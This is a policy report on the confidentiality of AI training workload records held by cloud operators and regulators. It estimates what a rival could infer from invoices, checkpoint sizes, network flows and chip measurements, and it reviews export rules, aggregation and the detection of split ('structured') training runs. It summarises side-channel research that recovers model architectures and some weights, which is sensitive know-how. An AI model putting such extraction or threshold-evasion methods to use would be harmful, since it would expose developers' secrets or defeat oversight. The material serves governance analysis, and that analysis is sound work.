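# Confidentiality of training workload records held by compute operators and regulators

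## Training workload records and who holds them

A training workload record is any record that a company running AI data centers keeps about a job that trains an AI model on its machines. These records include invoices, power readings, network measurements, access logs and even the job's code and data. The companies keep most of them to run their business. Governments have taken an interest because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing, and someone other than the model's developer holds records of it. The same records can expose the developer's designs and plans. Confidentiality here means the legal rules and technical arrangements that determine who may see which records and for what purpose.

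This report concerns three parties. The customer is the AI developer running the training job. The compute operator runs the data center. Large operators include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. The regulator is the public body seeking information about the job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the operator as an intermediary between the other two, much like banks and airlines, which the law already requires to keep records on their customers and check their identities.

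Some compute operators are also AI developers. Meta trains models in its own data centers, and Google both rents out chips and competes with some of the developers who rent them. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use, since a company could otherwise avoid the rules by never listing itself as a customer.

### The records one training job leaves behind

Suppose a developer rents 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a widely used AI processor, for 60 days. This job produces information that the operator might hold at each of five rough levels, from the customer's name to the contents of the job.

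1. Customer identity. Before the job starts the operator needs a legal name, a contact, a means of payment and a signed contract. Its security staff will also log each sign-in, to catch stolen accounts.
2. Billing. Operators charge by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. This job comes to about 5.9 million of them, and the invoice shows when they began and ended.
3. Cluster-level measurements. A cluster is the whole group of machines wired together for the job. The operator tracks its total power draw, the traffic on its network and its use of storage, because cooling has to keep up and congested links slow everyone down.
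4. Node-level measurements. A node is a single server, typically with eight chips, so this job occupies 512 of them. The measurements include how busy each chip is, how much memory it uses, how hot it runs and how many errors it throws. With thousands of chips running for two months some will fail, and maintenance staff need to find the bad ones.
5. Workload contents: the training code, the data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which in effect are the model). All of this sits on the operator's disks and passes through its chips. The operator ordinarily has no business reason to read it.

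At a minimum, according to Heim and colleagues, operators already have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Many collect a good deal more for marketing, service analysis, optimization and legal compliance. These records cover the first two levels and part of the next two. How much of the fourth level they cover depends on the service, since an operator that rents out bare machines sees less of what happens inside them than one that also manages the software.

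The second level already reveals a lot about a training run. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that an operator can convert chip-hours into the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, the usual measure of a run's size. This means multiplying the chip-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, the chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that peak the job achieved. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the example job would come to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed.

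No job runs at full speed, though. If this one ran at 40% of peak, a plausible figure for large training runs, the total drops to about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference can matter legally, because the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The example job passes that threshold only if utilization was above roughly 48%. Utilization can't be determined from the invoice, but it could be from the fourth level's chip measurements, so a regulator who only wants to know whether a job passed the threshold can end up asking for fairly sensitive records.

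Heim and colleagues think billing and basic usage data would also probably let operators tell a training run from inference (running a finished model for its users). But they say that in 2024 an operator could not verify what type of data a customer had trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without direct access to code and data.

### Why a regulator would want them

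Most of what governments know about large training runs comes from the developers. Heim and colleagues worry that this self-reporting may become less reliable as the incentives to obscure results grow. A compute operator's records provide a second account of these runs, which exists whether or not the developer reports them.

The simplest use of training workload records is to check thresholds. If a law imposes duties on training runs above a certain size, the records can help identify runs that exceeded it but that developers did not report. This requires identity and usage data for a small number of very large customers. It is harder when a developer splits its work among several operators, because none of them sees all of it. Egan and Heim therefore want operators to cooperate with one another and with government to limit evasion.

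Officials also want to follow trends, such as how a country's computing capacity is distributed or how AI affects its electricity demand, and customers' names are of little use for this. After a harmful incident, however, the authorities may want to trace a model back to the people who trained it. That requires detailed records about one customer, kept long enough to be available when the authorities investigate. A regime that doesn't distinguish between these purposes will tend to collect whatever the most demanding one requires.

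Egan and Heim argue that this kind of oversight need not reduce privacy, because the operator already has the usage data. This reasoning seems sound for collection but inadequate for disclosure. A customer whose usage data is held by an operator has not thereby agreed to share it with a regulator, still less with anyone who can later obtain it from the regulator. The operator's records are also less useful as a check on the developer's account when the two are the same company, because the records then come from the firm under scrutiny.

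### The law in December 2026

Much of the writing on this subject, including the two papers above, dates from when the United States seemed about to require operators to report. Egan and Heim observed in October 2023 that American cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing. Later that month President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. It also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model.

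President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duties. Commerce proposed its cloud rule in January 2024 and took comments that spring, but never issued a final version. The proposal's identity checks rested partly on a January 2021 order about malicious cyber activity, so a later administration could probably revive them more easily than the training reports.

The duties now in force come from export control, the law governing who abroad may receive sensitive American technology. For years that law had little to do with cloud services. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers it, concluded in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Under that interpretation, a Chinese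 company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent time on one in Malaysia.

Commerce began to close this gap in January 2026. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) lists "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" by the recipient as one condition for licensed chip sales to China and Macau, to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the larger change in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

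The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The license requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centers that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the total is counted across "linked" data centers, which share work over a network as if they were one.

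TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, that is 989 times 16, or about 15,800. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

This is a small cluster by the standards of leading developers. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the old executive order required a report. The new threshold applies to the capacity a customer can use, whereas the executive order's threshold for models applied to the number of operations a job used. An operator can usually work out capacity from the contract and the list of allocated chips, without measuring the job.

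The operator does need a good deal of information about who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers to perform "robust due diligence", which extends to direct and indirect ownership by companies or persons in the listed countries. The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop. A customer's name and invoice do not establish what kind of system it is running, so an operator that relies on this exemption may have to look at measurements of the workload or take the customer's word for it.

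Under the rule, chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that someone files reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the American companies file these reports monthly, while Morrison Foerster put the duty on whoever exports or transfers the chips. These can be the same firm, as when an American operator ships chips to its own data center in Johor, but they need not be. On either reading, the duty arises from a shipment of chips and not from the start of a training run, so it is narrower than the label "remote access" might suggest.

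Under the notice, anyone who includes confidential information in a public comment on the rule must mark each confidential page, begin the file's name with "BC", cite the legal authority for withholding the information and supply a public version. The bureau will publish any file whose name lacks the right prefix. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export regulations, directs the Commerce Department to withhold license applications and required reports from the public unless the Secretary finds that release would serve the national interest, but it does not let the department withhold them from Congress.

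Outside export control, rules for operators are mainly proposals. The EU and several American states regulate developers, under laws with their own confidentiality provisions. Heim and colleagues propose that American operators record and validate domestic customers as well, if those customers use computing on the scale of the most advanced models. Malaysia said on November 12, 2026 that it was considering a law to oversee data center operations and the use of high-performance chips, according to a Reuters report that 박 (2026) cites in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

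### Who the records may need protection from

Calling workload records "confidential" means little without specifying who should not see them. Five audiences could obtain the records, each by a different route, and a safeguard against one may not stop the others.

- Rivals are the most obvious. They include other developers, but also the operator's own model-building teams, who may work a few doors away from the people who keep the logs.
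- The public, including journalists and researchers, can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which obliges the agency to release them unless an exemption applies. This audience has a claim of its own, since people who live with the risks and the power demand of large training runs have reason to want to know about them.
- Litigants can seek records through a subpoena or a court's discovery process. An author suing a developer over copyright, for instance, might want evidence of what the developer trained on and when.
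- Other agencies may want records that a company handed over for a different purpose. Data that an operator gave to a safety regulator could interest tax officials, antitrust lawyers or the police.
- Foreign states can steal records, or demand them under their own law if the data center or the operator's staff are on their territory. The customer may see its own government's regulator in the same light: to a ministry in Brasília that rents chips from an American company, Washington is the foreign state.

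## What each kind of record reveals about a customer

Of the five audiences, rival developers can learn the most from a workload record, because their engineers train similar models on the same chips and know what numbers are normal. It is therefore reasonable to grade the records by what these engineers could work out from each one and from several together.

In a hypothetical case, a developer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days to train a large language model, and the operator's records of the job later reach a competitor.

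### From an invoice to a model

The invoice shows 40,000 chips and 90 days, or 86.4 million chip-hours. Over 7,776,000 seconds, and at an assumed 40% of peak speed, that comes to:

40,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The 40% is a guess. At 30% the total would be 0.9 × 10^26, and at 50% it would be 1.5 × 10^26. A competitor can guess more accurately than most people because it knows what its own jobs achieve. The main run would be smaller than estimated if the contract covered several jobs or the chips sat idle while engineers fixed a fault. The true total could be nearly double the estimate if the job used 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit.

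Even a rough figure for training compute is useful to outsiders. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's cloud invoices would have narrowed those estimates considerably.

The next record, the size of checkpoint files, can reveal how many parameters (individual weights) a customer's model has. A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume after a crash, and the operator's storage system logs the size of each one. A common training setup stores about 14 bytes per parameter: two for the working copy, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide on the next adjustment. With that setup, a 14-terabyte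 checkpoint implies a model with about a trillion parameters.

This step fails if the developer saves something different. If the running averages are stored at half the precision, each parameter takes 10 bytes, and a 14-terabyte file would hold 1.4 trillion parameters. If the file contained only the working copy, it would hold 7 trillion. The competitor may be able to tell what the files contain, because developers usually save a separate copy of the finished weights at the end. A 2-terabyte file on the last day, after weeks of 14-terabyte files, would be consistent with a trillion parameters at two bytes each.

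The last step gives the amount of training data. It uses a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, which makes six. So:

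D ≈ (1.2 × 10^26) ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 20 trillion tokens

The method can be checked against Meta's Llama 3, because Meta published the details. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a study of cloud training platforms, reports 16,384 H100s and 54 days for the 405-billion-parameter version. The same steps at 40% utilization yield about 12 trillion tokens, whereas Meta reported 15.6 trillion. The estimate is uncomfortably close for such a rough calculation. It is about a fifth too low, largely because the 54 days covered only part of the run.

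The rule is much less accurate for mixture-of-experts models, which many leading developers now build. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, but use only a few for each token. The checkpoint holds all the parameters, but the compute per token depends on the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. Applying the rule to all 671 billion would give about 0.8 trillion training tokens, but DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion. In the invented run, if a tenth of the trillion parameters were active, the same compute would have covered about 200 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion.

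The factor of six also doesn't hold for some training methods. Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. This raises the factor to about eight and, if the 40% counts the repeated work, lowers the estimate to 15 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Much of the computing goes to generating text, so the rule is of little use for that stage.

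### What the other records add

A competitor with several records can correct many of these errors. Storage logs show how much data the job read. Developers often store each token as a four-byte number, so 20 trillion tokens would take up about 80 terabytes. If the logs show 320 terabytes of reads, that suggests 80 trillion tokens, and applying the rule in reverse gives about 256 billion active parameters. The competitor can combine this with the checkpoint to conclude that the model is a mixture of experts with roughly a quarter of its parameters active, which no single record shows.

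If the data set occupied only 80 terabytes on disk, the job probably went through it four times, and the developer may be running short of good text. But storage figures are easy to misread. Several groups of chips may each fetch the same file, the operator may hold popular files in a cache that the logs do not cover, and the four-byte rule does not apply to images and video.

The names in a workload log can reveal more than the numbers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every workload so that auditors can check how much computing goes to research, and it gives a made-up sample log. One research job in it used 96,000 chip-hours and a data set called "web-mix-v9", under the user name "mchen". Other entries list models called "m6-preview" and "misuse-clf-3". From these labels a rival could learn that a sixth-generation model exists in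 some form, that the web data is in its ninth version, that the company is on its third misuse classifier, and whom it might try to hire. A folder named after a newspaper or a hospital chain would interest litigants.

Developers can fix much of this by using meaningless labels, though this is less convenient for their engineers. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the shares of computing that go to research, customers and other uses, which is much less revealing. Anthropic has already published figures of this kind voluntarily in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.

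Schedules are simpler to interpret, and a salesperson at the operator could do it without technical skill. A competitor who learns that a customer's reservation ends on May 30 knows when the main training run should finish. If the same customer has also booked a large block of chips for inference from September, the competitor can roughly estimate the release date and time its own announcement around it.

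The job history includes abandoned experiments. Developers usually train many small models before committing to a large one. Suppose one job used 2,000 chips for three weeks, about a million chip-hours, and then stopped. The chips' error logs show no fault, and no similar job ever ran again. The developer probably gave up on an idea. A rival who can tell what the idea was, perhaps from the job's name, can avoid using a million chip-hours to test it. This inference is less certain than the arithmetic above, since a team might also stop because it got its answer early or lost its budget.

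Total power draw reveals mostly the same things as the invoice, but more people can see it, including the electricity company. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a peak of 8.4 kilowatts for an H100 server during training. At eight chips a server, the invented run would need 5,000 servers and draw up to 42 megawatts before cooling, so anyone with the meter readings can estimate the number of chips. Thousands of chips also speed up and pause together, so a site's load swings by megawatts in time with the training. According to Vercellino and colleagues, the largest cloud companies rarely disclose their facilities' loads because they consider them business-sensitive. When a group of these companies did publish the power profile of a large training run, it covered a few minutes and gave only relative values, without the absolute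 wattage needed to estimate the number of chips.

### How network records show the way a model is split

The invented model needs 14 terabytes of memory just to hold its checkpoint, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The developer has to spread one copy of the model over at least 175 chips and then run many copies side by side. Developers commonly divide the work in three ways. In data parallelism, each copy of the model trains on different text, and the copies compare results at the end of every step. In pipeline parallelism, successive layers of the model sit on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within a layer, usually among the chips of one server. Finding a combination that keeps tens of thousands of chips busy takes a lot of expert work, and a competitor would want to copy it.

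Jiang and colleagues at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong showed that the operator can recover much of this combination from records it already has. They wanted to find slow links and faulty switches on a large training platform. Customers kept their settings private, so the engineers could see which machines a customer had rented but not how its jobs used them. But the network switches recorded which machine sent data to which, when, and how much.

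The system could tell jobs apart in these records because chips communicate only with other chips in the same job. From one minute of records, it sorted 2,880 chips into 19 jobs, and the jobs' owners confirmed the result. It could also distinguish pipeline-parallel from data-parallel traffic. Pipeline messages between two chips are all the same size, while the data-parallel exchange at the end of each step is far larger and breaks up into pieces of various sizes. On five jobs with 1,024 chips each, the system used one minute of records to label every pair of communicating chips correctly. For another job of that size, it reconstructed the timeline of each training step to within 0.3% of what the job's own profiling software recorded.

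This is the best evidence available on what an operator's records reveal, because it concerns real training jobs on a commercial platform. However, Jiang and colleagues could check their results only for customers inside the company. They could not observe tensor parallelism, because the switches do not carry traffic within a server. They also did not try to infer the size or shape of the models.

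A rival could probably also infer the model's size, because the amount of data a chip sends at the end of each step depends on how many parameters it holds. If the invented run divided each copy of the model among 200 chips, each would hold 5 billion parameters and send roughly 20 gigabytes per step. Someone who saw the 20 gigabytes and knew the split could calculate that the model had a trillion parameters without seeing a checkpoint. The timeline would help them estimate the number of tokens per step, a setting that affects how well training goes and that developers tune carefully. If a step takes 10 seconds, the earlier arithmetic implies about 26 million tokens. Mixture-of-experts models would make these inferences harder, since their chips also send each other tokens to reach the right experts.

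### What measurements of a chip can reveal

Computer security researchers have spent years trying to recover a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) by measuring the hardware while it runs. They usually assume an outside attacker, but their results matter here because operators collect some of the same signals.

Different operations draw different amounts of power. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimeters of a graphics chip's power cable and recorded the signal as a network processed its input. They could reconstruct the layers in order, along with their dimensions, for networks as deep as ResNet-101, an image-recognition model with 101 layers. The signal depended on the kind of operation and hardly at all on the numbers involved, so a measurement like this can expose a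 model's design without exposing its weights or data.

In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) replaced the sensor with the power meter built into server processors, which software can read 1,000 times a second. This makes their study closer to an operator's telemetry. They trained their system on 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 new ones from the same broad families. It recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75% accuracy and scored 99.60% on the layers' settings. However, the models ran on ordinary processors, and training a large model requires specialized chips.

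Even totals can reveal a model's architecture. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2023) used summary profiles of a graphics chip, which list the low-level routines it ran and the time each took, but not their order. The method picked the right architecture out of 90 candidates every time when the hardware matched, and 75% of the time on a different chip. The three most informative routines were nearly enough on their own. But a developer's unpublished design would not be among the candidates, so the method could at best name its nearest relative. Operators' ordinary monitoring also doesn't usually record the names of routines.

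In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues used radio emissions from five consumer graphics chips to reconstruct 260 model architectures that their system had not encountered in training. The system identified layer types with 97.6% accuracy and layer settings with 94.0%. The method worked at up to about six meters, and through a concrete wall.

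The 97.6% figure slightly overstates the method's performance, because it is the share of moments in the recording that the system labeled correctly. The reconstructed layer sequences needed about one correction for every seven layers on average, and more for the deepest networks. Accuracy on layer types also fell to 70.5% when the system was trained on one generation of chips and tested on another. Xiao and colleagues left large language models that run across several chips to future work.

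These four studies all tried to recover a model's design, whereas *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover its weights. With a probe right next to a small Nvidia chip made for devices such as robots, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They also tested a language model with about a billion parameters on a high-end consumer chip, and could still pick up some information about the weights from a meter away through glass. In one trial, they assumed that they already knew the seven neighboring weights and used two million recordings to rank 5,106 candidate values for each of three weights. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. A large model can have a trillion weights. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the signal at this distance is not yet practical and that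 extracting a whole model remains hard.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

None of these chip-level experiments involved a training run close to the scale of the invented one. They measured finished models processing inputs on a single device, and most of the models were image networks that are tiny by 2026 standards. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a current data-center chip, but only to tell training from other work.

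How often someone takes a measurement probably matters most. Gao and colleagues report that Maia and colleagues' method needed at least 47,000 readings a second. Xiao and colleagues used 10,000, and Gao and colleagues used 1,000. Vercellino and colleagues took 10 when they measured H100s for energy planning, and many operators log less often. If the invented model has 100 equal layers and all its parameters are active, eight chips would push a batch of 4,096 tokens through one layer in about 26 milliseconds. At 10 readings a second, each reading would blur about four layers together, while 1,000 a second would give about 26 readings per layer. An operator's routine telemetry is therefore too coarse for the laboratory methods, though it easily picks out a 10-second training step. Customers would lose this protection if a regulator asked for much finer measurements to verify something else.

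These methods also have less to find in a frontier model. Large language models mostly repeat the same kind of layer, so a rival could already guess most of the list of layer types, which is what the laboratory systems recover best. The valuable details are the exact dimensions, the arrangement of experts and anything new. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their system struggles with layer types and settings missing from its training data. It would therefore miss parts of a novel design, although an engineer looking at the traces might still notice something odd.

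Other differences make snooping easier. An operator doesn't need a hidden antenna, because its meters are inside the machines, and it knows which chips each customer is using. The drop in accuracy on unfamiliar hardware gives customers little protection, since operators and rival developers own the same kinds of chips and can practice on them. Because the layers of a language model are so alike, a close look at one chip's share of the model might reveal much about the rest.

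On balance, a regime should assume that network records already reveal information about customers at production scale. It should also treat high-frequency chip measurements with caution because they could reveal a model's architecture, although nobody has shown this for a frontier training run. Recovery of weights from measurements is too unlikely to shape the rules, since anyone who wants the weights would do better to target the checkpoint files.

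### How long the records stay sensitive

A planned release date is no longer useful to a rival once the model is out. The model's size loses value more slowly, as competitors overtake the model and the developer moves on to the next one. How a developer splits its models across chips can stay valuable for longer, because it may use the same training software for several generations of models. Information about data sources may stay sensitive the longest, because copyright holders can sue years after the training run.

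Developers' behavior is only a rough guide to these periods. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share data on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Yet in late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves covering several years, including recent models, to support proposals for pacing AI development. A developer may therefore disclose a recent secret when it sees a reason to. The periods below are judgments that assume a competent rival is reading the record. The rows run roughly from the least revealing record to the most.

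| Record | What it reveals | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and contract | Who trains where, and on what terms | Until the relationship is public; prices until the next negotiation |
| Reservation dates | End of training and likely release date | Until the model's release |
| Total power draw | Approximate number of chips; starts, stops and the rhythm of training | One to two years |
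| Invoice in chip-hours | Total FLOP, to within about a factor of two | One to two years |
| Routine chip telemetry (a few readings a second or fewer) | Utilization, which sharpens the FLOP estimate; faults and pauses | One to two years |
| Checkpoint sizes | Total number of parameters | One to two years, or until the developer publishes the figure |
| Storage reads | Amount of training data and number of passes; with the invoice and checkpoint sizes, the share of active parameters | Two to three years |
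| Network flow records | How the model is split across chips, step time and possibly model size | As long as the developer uses the same training system, often several years |
| High-frequency chip measurements (1,000 readings a second or more) | Possibly the type and size of layers | As long as the developer builds on the same architecture |
| Job history, including failed runs | Research directions and abandoned ideas | Several years |
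| File, data set and user names | Data sources, unreleased models and who works on what | Plans until release; data sources for as long as anyone can sue |
| Code, data and weights | The model itself and how to build it | Code and weights until they are obsolete; personal or licensed data indefinitely |

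## Whether aggregated records would be enough

A regulator needs one number, the total compute used, to check whether a training run passed 10^26 FLOP. The operator calculates this total from records that reveal far more, so an obvious compromise is for the operator to send the total and keep the records. How well this works depends on what the regulator wants to check and what the operator adds up.

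### Adding up over time, machines and customers

Aggregation over time replaces a series of readings with an average or a total. If the operator of the hypothetical 40,000-chip run took nine measurements of every chip once a second for 90 days, it would have about 2.8 trillion readings. Hourly averages would hide the 10-second training steps, but a rival could still see when the run ended, or that the customer had given up on a smaller job after three weeks. A single total for six months would hide those dates too.

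Aggregating over machines replaces the figures for each chip or server with one figure for the cluster. This removes data on traffic between individual machines, which shows how a developer splits its model across them. The cluster's total power draw still shows the rhythm of training unless the operator also averages over time.

Neither kind of aggregation hides the customer. Even with both, the operator has a figure for how much computing a named developer used in half a year, and a rival would start from that figure to estimate model size and training data. Only combining several customers' totals conceals that figure, and this works poorly when there are few customers.

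A summary can also reveal too much if it is divided into too many separate totals. InferNet recognized model architectures from totals alone, because it had one for each low-level routine.

### Trends and thresholds

Studying national trends requires the least detail. Heim and colleagues suggest aggregated and anonymized usage statistics, which would let a government study, for instance, the gap between organizations that can afford large-scale computing and those that can't. Yearly totals of chip-hours and energy would be enough for most of this work. The EU already publishes data centers' energy figures only as summaries.

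A regulator needs a separate figure for each customer to tell whether that customer passed a threshold. The invoice is often enough because, as Heim and colleagues point out, a customer's total computing is an upper limit on the size of any single job. The earlier example of 4,096 H100s for 60 days comes to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, or 4.2 × 10^25 if the job used the faster 8-bit arithmetic. Either way, the job can't have passed 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator has no reason to ask for telemetry.

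The 40,000-chip run is harder to classify. At full 16-bit speed it would have used 3.1 × 10^26 operations, so it passed the threshold if the chips averaged more than about 33% of their peak. The operator can settle this by reporting the average utilization over the 90 days, and the regulator doesn't need the underlying readings.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes reporting totals for each customer if the US government limits how much computing foreign cloud companies can sell to certain customers. The operator would apply the usual FLOP formula to each job, add up each customer's jobs, and compare the result with the chip-hours it had billed. Twice a year, it would send the totals to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor. An operator that couldn't measure utilization would assume a default value or estimate it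 from power draw. To limit the intrusion, the reports could cover only customers in high-risk jurisdictions who use more than a certain number of chip-hours a quarter.

A default is good enough far from the threshold but nearly useless close to it. The proposal is also ambiguous, because totals "supported by billing and utilization records" could mean that the operator attaches those records or that it keeps them ready for inspection. This difference matters more for confidentiality than anything about the totals, and a rule should state plainly that the operator keeps the records.

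Rules that limit capacity, like the export rule of November 2026, need only the list of allocated chips.

### How little data identifies training

A customer may declare that its cluster only runs finished models for users. Checking this requires looking at what the chips are doing, but not very closely.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200. Some runs trained AI models, some ran models that were already trained, and others did unrelated work such as mining cryptocurrency or rendering video. A classifier built from 400 decision trees then classified each 30 seconds of readings as training or not.

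The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as 30. Accuracy stayed above 99% on a chip model absent from its training data, but other chips in that data had run many of the same jobs, so this result is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on unfamiliar kinds of work.

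A 3% false alarm rate would produce many wrong flags, because most jobs aren't training runs. Suppose a regulator screens 2,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training. If the same error rates held for whole jobs, the classifier would catch 99 of the 100 but also flag 58 of the other 1,900, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. Measuring for longer would help if the errors were random, but an unusual inference job will probably keep looking like training. Heim and colleagues had already warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, because a false report to a regulator could harm a customer.

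The experiments were also small. No run used more than eight chips, the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters, and the average run lasted under three minutes. Rahman and Tajdari did not test other makers' chips, such as Google's, or a service that answers many users at once, as much commercial inference does. They expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because the servers have to communicate so much, and this seems likely, but they haven't shown it.

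To avoid relying on the chip's own reports, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy for models it had not seen before. Always guessing "training" would have been 55% accurate. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power while the chip updated the model's weights.

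This study used only one chip and models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Its inference recordings covered the stage when a model reads its input, but not the slower stage when it writes an answer word by word. Both teams also found that deliberate disguise can fool some detectors, so a label is weaker evidence when a customer has a strong motive to hide.

The two methods pose very different risks to confidentiality. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, and the lowest rate they tried, which gave about 95% accuracy, was 38,000. Even that is far above the rate at which a recording might expose a model's layers. Rahman and Tajdari took one reading a second, which is far below that rate, so their method is the better choice for routine use, at least where the regulator has reason to trust the operator. A probe could be reserved for inspections.

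The measurements that Rahman and Tajdari describe as privacy-preserving do protect code, data and weights, but utilization and the number of chips together reveal a run's total FLOP. Heim and colleagues also cite work in which classifiers used ordinary server measurements to distinguish AI jobs of ten different architectures with 95% accuracy. It would be safer for the operator to run the classifier itself and report only the label.

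### When several operators share one run

The customer with the 40,000-chip run could instead rent 10,000 chips from each of four operators. At 40% of peak speed, each operator would supply about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. With a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, none of them would have to report the run, even though it uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

In banking, structuring means splitting a large payment to stay below a reporting limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) applies the idea to AI training. A developer could train a model in stages, passing it from one operator to the next, or run parts of the training at the same time and have them exchange updates. Detecting the first method requires adding up all of a customer's possible training jobs across accounts and operators. Detecting the second also requires checking whether jobs running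 at the same time send each other large amounts of data.

Seferis and Fist would screen each job against limits on its total operations, its speed, and the bandwidth between its servers. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training. A job that exceeds only one or two is "potentially training", and an inspector can examine it more closely. This rule is deliberately cautious, but it is probably out of date, because a company that serves a large mixture-of-experts model from many linked servers could now exceed all three limits without training anything.

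Because small workloads can add up to a large training run, one proposal is to set the limit on total operations at around 10^24, one hundredth of the reporting threshold. H100 chips running at full speed would reach that limit in about 281,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 400 chips running for a month. Linking records therefore means collecting figures on many customers who will never be subject to the law's duties. A regulator could reduce the harm by deleting the figures for every customer whose combined total stays low.

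Operators don't do this linking today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that their existing records include the core indicators for monitoring, but each company's records cover only its own customers, and developers' private data centers are left out. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten operators can host the largest training runs, so the number of companies involved should be manageable.

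Deciding who should combine the records is harder. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform on which cloud companies share information with one another, as banks do to detect fraud. But these companies compete, and several also build models, so Google might learn how much computing a rival developer rents from Amazon. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the commercial and antitrust problems with this kind of exchange. Having a public body or a neutral clearing house combine the records would avoid most of these problems.

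Seferis and Fist propose that operators use customer identifiers in place of legal names. This helps a little, but every operator has to use the same identifier for the same customer, and few companies could be at the top of the list. If a public formula turned names into identifiers, anyone could run it on the names of 50 known AI companies and decode the list in seconds. The body that links the records should issue the identifiers and keep the key.

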